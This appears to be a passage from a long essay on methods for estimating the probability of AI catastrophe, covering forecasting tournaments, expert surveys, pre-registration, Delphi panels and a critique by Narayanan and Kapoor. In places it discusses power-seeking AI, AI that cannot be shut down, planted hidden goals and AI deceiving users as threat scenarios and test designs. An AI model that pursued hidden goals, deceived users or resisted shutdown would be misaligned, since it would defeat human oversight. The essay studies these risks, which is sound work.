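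The organisers could also explore the reasons for a forecast by changing the question. After the tournament, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transforms the economy just as deeply, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and still six times as high with it, so the two groups disagree mostly about what happens after AGI arrives. Carlsmith's first premise similarly separates the question of whether highly capable systems become possible from the rest of his argument.

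People who were better at predicting others' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the highest scores had medians of 3% for AI catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction by 2100, far below those of AI experts as a whole, though five people are too few to be conclusive. If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, this favours the lower figures. But Hadshar warns that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot, so they could know each other's views without knowing more about the future.

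### A figure to disagree with

Karger, also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares the XPT to surveys of inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Karger wants policymakers to have similar reference figures for extinction risk.

Researchers have begun to use the XPT this way. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. Clancy points out that superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially, and he does not claim that their forecasts are right. But readers can replace either group's number with their own and see whether his conclusion changes.

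A shared set of questions can also show that a disagreement matters less than it seems. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the different risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although their probabilities of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. A funder could therefore decide where the next researcher should go without working out which group was right about extinction. The exception was a question that asked participants to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything on these risks. In the final survey, superforecasters answered it by putting nuclear weapons first and AI second.

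Defenders of composed estimates object that a median comes without an argument. This objection only partly applies to the XPT, because participants had to write explanations, which the teams summarized. Some sceptics thought an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing people in remote places, and some of the more worried participants thought an AI might need to succeed only once. But readers can't tell by how many percentage points either consideration changed the forecasts.

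Karger accepts part of this criticism. In the interview, he said that policymakers will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain the mechanisms behind a decision. He also mentioned research on why US intelligence agencies made so little use of accurate crowd forecasts. Staff had few incentives to take part, and decision-makers wanted explanations as well as numbers. An elicited estimate is therefore more useful for showing how unusual someone's view is than for justifying a policy.

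### A panel that answers repeatedly

The inflation surveys are useful largely because economists answer them repeatedly, whereas the XPT's figures end in October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute is attempting something closer to the inflation surveys with LEAP, a monthly survey of an expert panel made up of AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how repeating a survey can reveal changes in forecasters' views. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The comparison includes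 only the 264 people who answered both times, so the rise shows that people changed their minds, not that the panel's membership changed.

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The question sets nearly the same threshold as the XPT, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. But it asks for conditional forecasts, which means that panelists first assume one of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians for the experts:

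| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert thinks an AI catastrophe this century is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts' median estimate is 15% if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some who doubted that an event would ever reach the 10% threshold expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

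Panelists consider these smaller disasters much more likely. In the same wave, they estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. This threshold is far lower than a catastrophe, and lower than Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires ten times as much damage and power-seeking AI systems. An error that AI introduced into a power grid would count if it killed 50 people. Panelists most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Anyone who quotes the 62% or 70% as a probability of "AI disaster" should give the threshold too.

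### Why LEAP's figures do not show a change since 2022

In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12% for AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 10%, even when they assumed rapid progress. The two surveys are too different to show whether experts have become less worried.

XPT participants estimated an overall probability, which can't be calculated from LEAP's two conditional figures alone. If someone gives 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and thinks slow progress has a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%, their overall probability is 4%. If they reverse the chances, it is 8%. Anyone who expects something between the two scenarios also needs a figure for that case. But a person who considers rapid progress the most dangerous possibility should give an overall probability no higher than their figure for it. If most of LEAP's experts think that way, their overall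 median would be 10% or less, which is below the XPT's.

The bigger problem is that the XPT and LEAP asked different people. The XPT's figure comes from 30 AI specialists who had applied to join a tournament about human extinction. LEAP's experts include economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and the institute set out to follow their views on AI in general. LEAP's median might be lower because its panelists were less worried to begin with, even if every individual had become more worried since 2022. The XPT participants had also spent months reading and arguing before they gave their final answers. To measure a change in opinion, LEAP would have to ask the same panelists its own catastrophe question again.

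Fixing a question's wording in advance helps with such comparisons, but it can exclude events that many people would think relevant. In the same wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute followed the written criterion and ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had forecast early government intervention could still fairly feel they had been right.

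### Surveys of AI researchers

An ordinary survey reaches far more specialists than a tournament can, but asks much less of each one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 after earlier editions in 2016 and 2022. The team found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. A small pilot had shown that offering $50 increased the response rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The amount did not depend on how careful a respondent's forecasts were.

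The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

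The means are two or three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Newspapers and campaigners can therefore cite either the median of 5% or the mean of 16% from the same 1,321 answers. On a related question about how good or bad advanced AI would be in the long run, one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts also asked two versions of the question in 2022, and the median for each was the same then, although far fewer people answered.

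The median for losing control was twice the median for the first question, which is odd because the first question covers everything in the second. If humanity loses control of an advanced AI and the AI wipes us out, AI advances have caused our extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw more than one version, but the result suggests that many respondents answered quickly. Someone who had to justify both numbers to a team would probably have noticed the problem.

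The survey's median of 5% is close to the 3% for extinction from the XPT's AI experts, even though the XPT's question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100. Months of discussion and a reward for accuracy did not produce a very different answer from a short questionnaire. The agreement is mildly reassuring that both figures reflect what specialists believe, but it doesn't show that the specialists are right. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI but not, as far as they know, in forecasting.

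The survey is better evidence than the XPT of what AI researchers as a profession believe. Everyone on its list had published at one of six named venues, regardless of their views on extinction, and the team knows how many did not answer. The XPT had no comparable list of AI experts, but its participants had much stronger reasons to think hard.

### Who takes part and who declines

The survey had a response rate of 15%, which is fairly normal for a survey of its size but means that its results could in principle be very wrong. On one version of the question, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If every researcher who did not respond would have given less than 10%, the true share would be only about 6%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is at all likely. The team described the survey only vaguely in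 its invitations, so that people already worried about AI would not be especially keen to answer. It also looked for differences between respondents and non-respondents, and found none that would change the results much.

Selection is a more serious problem for the XPT's experts. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the full report as finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have long considered AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. So the experts may have shared some errors before the tournament began, and averaging helps least when errors are shared.

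The commenters also cite the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One argues that spending months in a forecasting tournament is a natural choice for a superforecaster but a strange one for a busy academic, so the academics who accept might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter offers this as a guess and suggests testing it by measuring participants' personalities.

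Superforecasters are also an unusual group, making up about 1.5% of people who had already chosen to take part in forecasting, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*. But they earned their status on unrelated questions, so they weren't selected for their opinions about AI. Supporters of tournaments can fairly say that this makes them more neutral than either Carlsmith's handpicked reviewers or AI specialists who volunteer to discuss extinction. However, most superforecasters know much less about AI.

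It isn't obvious how much participants should have to know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about the arguments behind their views. It found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher probabilities.

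Better-informed researchers may be more worried about AI because they have understood the danger, or because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Both could be true, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate their effects. A better test would teach the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and compare their forecasts with the other half's.

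Organisers can change a tournament's result by changing their definition of an expert. If the XPT's organisers had pooled the forecasts of its 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the median for AI extinction would probably have been much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to the experts' 3%. With 88 experts and 29 superforecasters, it would probably have been closer to 3%. The organisers published the two medians separately, which is more honest than pooling them but leaves readers to decide which group to believe.

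## The case for pre-registration and for combining methods

A researcher who finds their overall estimate implausible can adjust a premise, and a tournament organiser can wait for the answers before deciding whether to report the median or the mean. This can distort results even if everyone is honest, because people look hardest for mistakes when an answer surprises them and stop looking once it seems about right. Supporters of pre-registration want forecasters to make these choices publicly, before they know how the choices will affect the answer. Other sciences have used pre-registration long enough to provide some evidence of its effects.

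### What registration changed in other sciences

Suppose a team tests a useless heart drug and measures ten unrelated outcomes. By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant if a useless drug would produce an effect at least that large no more than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten outcomes passes this test by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team presents that outcome as the one it always meant to study, readers will wrongly conclude that the drug has an effect. If the team publicly names its main outcome beforehand, the chance of misleading readers this way is only 5%.

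Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, while all 25 later ones were. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) but in only 2 of the later ones (8%).

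This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim it did. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Their most useful evidence is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in almost half of the registered trials.

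Some psychology journals go further and publish *registered reports*, for which they review the plan and decide whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Registered reports stop authors from changing the hypothesis to fit the data and journals from rejecting a study because its hypothesis wasn't supported. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the difference. Ordinary pre-registration, without the early decision to publish, has a more mixed record in psychology.

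The amount of detail in the plan also matters. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. Many registrations were too vague to rule anything out. The results showed signs of less p-hacking when researchers had also published an analysis plan. A forecaster who registers only an intention to "ask experts about AI risk" should therefore expect no benefit.

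### What a risk estimate can fix in advance

A clinical trial team must register its plan before the patients' results come in. An estimate of AI catastrophe has no such results, but forecasters still learn things that could tempt them to change their method, first when they combine separate numbers into a total and again when news about AI arrives after they publish. Before each of these moments, a plan can fix the question, the method of combining numbers, the numbers themselves, and how much each possible finding would change them.

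Fixing the question means writing the resolution criteria before anyone answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts about 24 AI risks and had to decide how large a financial loss would count as catastrophic. They first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test showed that some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. The change was harmless because the main survey hadn't started. If they had made it after seeing the answers, readers would have had good reason to wonder whether they did so because they disliked the result.

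Pre-registering a method means publishing the list of premises and the formula for the total in advance. An organiser who has already promised to report the median can't later switch to the mean to attract more attention with a higher figure.

The numbers are the easiest part to commit to, since a forecaster only has to publish them with a date. Other people can then see when the forecaster changes their mind, and can grade any forecast that resolves. Carlsmith published both his figures, about 5% and above 10%, with dates. But readers can't tell from a date how many other totals an author tried in private first.

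Fixing the size of updates is the most demanding part. Forecasters have to say beforehand how far a particular finding would move them, and simple arithmetic limits what they can say. Today's probability must equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose Maria gives AI catastrophe a 5% probability, and expects to learn next year whether a certain safety method works. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will fail, in which case she would move to 15%. If it succeeds, she has to move down to 2.5%, because

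0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

If Maria says that success would leave her at 5%, she contradicts herself, because her probability today should then be 7%. Writing down both possibilities exposes the mistake. Without that record, a worried forecaster can treat an AI accident as proof of danger and a quiet year as a sign that the systems are hiding their intentions. A sceptic can just as easily treat the quiet year as reassuring and the accident as a welcome warning that will lead to better rules.

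The most detailed example of fixed updates concerns cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much damage attackers would do if AI could solve particular hacking problems. When a new AI system solves a harder problem, anyone can look up the estimates the experts already gave for that level of ability.

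None of the estimates in the earlier sections fixes all four things. Carlsmith published a formula and dated numbers but no rule for revising them, so readers couldn't predict or check his later increase. The XPT's organisers wrote precise questions before the first forecast, but the participants stopped updating in October 2022. LEAP's conditional forecasts come closest to fixing an update, since readers can check in 2030 whether the slow or the rapid scenario is closer to what happened. But the panelists didn't promise to adopt the matching figure, and AI progress may well fall between the two scenarios.

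### Practising on AI systems

Forecasters can predict how AI systems will perform on tests and find out within days whether they were right, which they can't do with catastrophes. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes using such predictions as a formal check on AI companies. A company that needs a regulator's permission to release a system would submit its own test results. The regulator would then design new tests, describe them to the company's staff, and have the staff predict whether the system will pass each one, supervising them so that they can't run the tests first. If their predictions are hardly better than coin flips, the company doesn't understand how its system behaves in new situations, and the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

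This is a proposal, and Chan reports no actual predictions. He doubts that it is always worth the trouble, because a company that is unsure about its system could run more tests without predicting anything. Everyone may also be about equally bad at predicting the results, in which case the scores wouldn't help a regulator tell one company from another. Penalties are hard to set too, because punishing a company more for underestimating a dangerous ability than for overestimating one, though it seems sensible, would give the company a reason to exaggerate. Some social scientists already do something similar with ordinary experiments, by collecting colleagues' predictions before they release a result.

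Pre-registration could also improve the evidence that goes into risk estimates. Carlsmith's third premise, for example, depends on how hard it is to build AI systems that don't seek power. Researchers study this partly by observing how AI systems behave in invented situations. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such experiments are especially easy to manipulate, even by accident. A researcher can choose among dozens of AI models and word the instructions in countless ways, and each attempt takes seconds and costs pennies.

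Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether AI models, like people, show *anchoring*, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models from different families that agreed with each other and present their agreement as confirmation.

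Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to register the exact version of the model, the full wording of the instructions, the rules for discarding answers, and the number of variations they have already tried. Readers need that last number to update a risk estimate. If a team tried 500 sets of instructions before one made an AI system deceive its user, the result should raise the estimate less than if the first set had done so.

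Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, find it hard to see the point of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying one version after another. This applies even more strongly to risk estimates, because a researcher can change 40% to 50% in a spreadsheet for free and without anyone else knowing.

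### Objections to registering a risk estimate

If nobody knows what AI will be doing in 2090, a pre-registered estimate for that year is still a guess, and registration might make people trust it too much. In a drug trial, the patients' results arrive after registration and can show that the researchers were wrong, but forecasters of AI catastrophe won't get such a correction in time. For them, registration removes only the error that comes from choosing a method because it gives the answer they want.

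That error can still be large. Someone who saw both the mean and the median of the twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report before choosing between them could change the headline figure by a factor of six. But the reviewers' answers differed by far more than that, and pre-registration would not bring them closer together.

A determined author could also register several plans, one leading to 1% and another to 20%, and later mention only the convenient one. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about their earlier attempts, but thinks that a public record makes lying riskier. This reassurance is weaker for risk models than for experiments, because laboratories tend to leave data and computer logs, while someone who multiplies six numbers in private leaves nothing to inspect. It would help more if other people supplied the numbers, because even an author who registered ten plans wouldn't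 know what estimate each would produce.

Any single plan is somewhat arbitrary, even when its author is honest. The author could have chosen three premises instead of six, or the geometric mean of odds instead of the median. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of reasonable versions and reporting all the results. For instance, an organiser could promise to publish all three averages and name one beforehand as the main figure.

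The most serious objection is that a fixed model can miss a new route to disaster. When Murray and colleagues chose which cyberattacks to model, they dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That was reasonable for hobbyists without much help. But if AI made hobbyists capable of such attacks, the danger would rise while the model's estimate stayed the same.

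A plan can allow for some of this. It can include an entry for "everything else", much as Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass one of his premises. It can also set rules for changing the model, which Vaccaro calls staged preregistration. For example, the organisers might promise to add a route if most reviewers in a named group think it has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they then publish the results of the old and new models together, readers can see how much of the change comes from the new route. The "everything else" figure is still a guess, though, and may need to be large for a technology as unfamiliar as advanced AI.

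Some people who like pre-registration in principle think its drawbacks are too great. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post, considers a registry linked to a journal that would publish failed experiments as well as successful ones. It concludes that this "doesn't seem like a very good idea" because good reviewers may have better uses for their time, some safety research will stay private, and researchers shouldn't have to publish a dangerous result because they registered the experiment. Private research is a particular problem for forecasters who fix their updates in advance. A forecaster can announce that a certain finding would double their estimate, but they can't make that update if an AI company keeps the finding to itself.

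### Letting experts supply the numbers

An author who composes an estimate can see the total while choosing the numbers, and elicited medians don't show which steps people disagree about. Some researchers therefore want a small team to write the model and a larger group to estimate its inputs. Superforecasters have already done a version of this by giving probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises.

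The usual way to collect the inputs is the *Delphi method*, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Its core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Participants first answer alone and give their reasons. A coordinator then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and participants can revise. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. The feedback also exposes misunderstandings, since someone who misread a question will see that their answer is far from everyone else's.

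The survey by Saeri and colleagues is one of the largest Delphi studies of AI risk, but its experts gave finished probabilities instead of inputs to a model. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 sets of answers. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

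Assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Each fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but the XPT defined catastrophe much more narrowly, as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy.

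The survey also shows why a model is useful. Nobody can work out the probability of at least one of these catastrophes from the 24 figures alone. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all the risks depended on the same few events, it could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated, and say they didn't ask about the combined probability. Anyone building a model would have to state which causes the risks share.

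### A risk model with inputs from experts

Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates the damage that attackers should be expected to do in a year:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack.

To succeed, attackers have to complete a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then running their own software on it. As in Carlsmith's argument, each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, and the model multiplies these probabilities. The team first estimated every value for a world without useful AI, using past incidents, published statistics and specialists' advice.

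The team then ran a Delphi study on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors, and for each one the team picked five hacking problems of increasing difficulty from a standard AI test. For each problem, the experts estimated the factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve that problem and all the easier ones. This could mean 50 estimates per person, although the team skipped factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them, and the expert's reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this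 format reduces overconfidence.

The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered alone again. Because they met, the study was only a modified Delphi. A workshop lets people ask questions that written comments would never settle, but it also gives the most confident speaker more influence.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals. Taking all the values from one expert at a time is important because someone who expects AI to help attackers with one step will often expect it to help with the others, and multiplying the group's median for each step would lose that connection. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises has the same drawback.

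The answers show that the task was hard. Experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, where their disagreement grew as the hacking problems got harder. One expert apparently ignored the starting value for a world without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. The team also tested whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average reported more uncertainty. On a scale where 1 means they always did, the experts' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

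Nine people took weeks or months to cover one model, so for the other eight the team had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where both sets of estimates were available, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts predicted far larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Most of the project's results therefore depend on a substitute for human experts that produced very different estimates of total damage when the two were compared. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

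Applying the method to AI catastrophe would be harder still. The team could take its starting values from the history of ransomware, but no AI system has ever taken control of a country. The team's models also measure money lost in a year and are not meant to cover extinction. The structure should be useful anyway, because it lets an outsider find exactly which factor two experts disagree on, as Carlsmith's premises do.

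The companion paper recommends keeping the same experts for a whole model, since answering one question helps them with the next, but this conflicts with hiding the total from them. An expert who supplies every input can multiply them and adjust the ones that produce an unwelcome answer, just as a lone author can. Giving each step to a different group would prevent this but would lose the connections between steps. Keeping the same experts seems better for AI catastrophe, where the steps share so many causes, and using a panel at least means that one person's adjustments can't determine the result.

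### An invented example

The following protocol is an illustration, and all of its numbers are made up. A team wants to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, as the XPT defined it, by the end of 2060. Its model has three steps:

1. Companies widely use AI systems that can run large organisations without human help.
2. If so, AI systems that nobody can shut down cause over $1 trillion of damage.
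3. If so, the damage grows into an AI catastrophe.

A fourth entry covers every route that skips one of these steps, such as a pandemic that terrorists engineer with an AI system's help.

In January, the team publishes the question, the steps, the names of the five panelists and the formula: multiply each panelist's figures for the three steps, add their figure for other routes, and take the median of the five totals. The team also names one finding that will change the estimate. Independent testers will plant hidden goals in some AI systems and see whether developers can detect them, and the developers will fail the test if they miss more than half. Each panelist must say beforehand what figure they will give for step 2 if the developers pass and if they fail.

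In March, the panelists answer alone. In April, they see each other's answers and reasons, with names removed, and may revise their own answers once. In May, the team applies the formula and publishes everything.

| Panelist | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Other routes | Total | Step 2 if developers fail | Total if developers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 25% | 0.35% |
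| B | 60% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 50% | 1.7% |
| C | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 35% | 3.05% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1% | 9% | 80% | 13.8% |
| E | 40% | 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 11% | 0.74% |

The published estimate is the median total, 0.8%. Without a registered formula, the team could have reported the mean total, 2.5%, or multiplied the medians for the steps together and added the median for other routes to get 1.5%.

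All five panelists think there is a 25% chance that the developers will fail. Panelist B would raise step 2 from 20% to 50% if they fail, so B has to lower it to 10% if they pass, because a quarter of 50% plus three-quarters of 10% is 20%. The same calculation for the others gives a median total of 0.5% if the developers pass and 1.7% if they fail.

Two years later, the developers fail the test, and the estimate rises to 1.7% without another survey. By then, some panelists may think this is too low, perhaps because the developers missed nearly all the hidden goals rather than just over half. They can publish a higher figure if they label it as a departure from the plan and explain what the plan didn't account for.

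## The case against relying on any of these probabilities

A published protocol like the invented one lets readers check how a team got from five people's answers to 0.8%, but those people may have had no good basis for their answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody has a good basis for putting a probability on human extinction from AI. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments acting on such forecasts, but they don't mind them as an academic exercise and think private companies may find them helpful.

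Some of the best-known figures come with no method. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly any of the coverage examined where such claims came from.

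### What could support a probability

A forecaster could support a probability with how often similar events have happened, a reliable theory of how the event would come about, or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can offer any of these for extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, such as those in the same city. This set of past cases is called a *reference class*. No class is uniquely correct. A 20-year-old with a sports car belongs among young drivers, sports-car drivers and drivers in the same city, and each group has its own accident rate. But the choice of class might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate.

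An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can depend entirely on the choice of reference class. Counting earlier inventions that people feared would end the world gives a rate of zero, but counting species that met a more intelligent competitor gives an alarming one. Researchers have also tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

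Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. They agree that this kind of reasoning is useful in politics, but think extinction from AI is much further from anything that has happened before.

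A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts occur from the thousands of smaller ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalents for AI assume that a human-level system would need about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less secure, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control. Carlsmith's six premises look more like a theory, and multiplying their probabilities is sound, but his 40% for the third premise is still a personal judgment.

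That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the XPT the best exercise of its kind. Yet a quarter of its AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The forecasters' written explanations didn't help Narayanan and Kapoor choose between the two. One explanation was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

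Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't decide whom to trust by comparing track records, because a record on ordinary questions can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability, but G never reports less than 1%. G's answers are therefore too high on about one question in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. On average, this worsens G's Brier score by about 0.0000003 per question, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would have the better score.

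The figure of a trillion questions assumes that F and G answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 would be enough. Only the 800 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter, so a tournament devoted to rare events could in principle expose G. But if G's minimum were one in a million, it would take about eight million questions about events rarer than that. The argument is weaker than it first appears against someone who says 1% for everything, but still strong against the tiny probabilities that some superforecasters give for extinction.

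Combining forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do share one, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because giving a high figure has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. They would rather policymakers ignored a bare survey average, and would themselves choose the superforecasters' figures if they had to use any.

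### Reasons a government can defend in public

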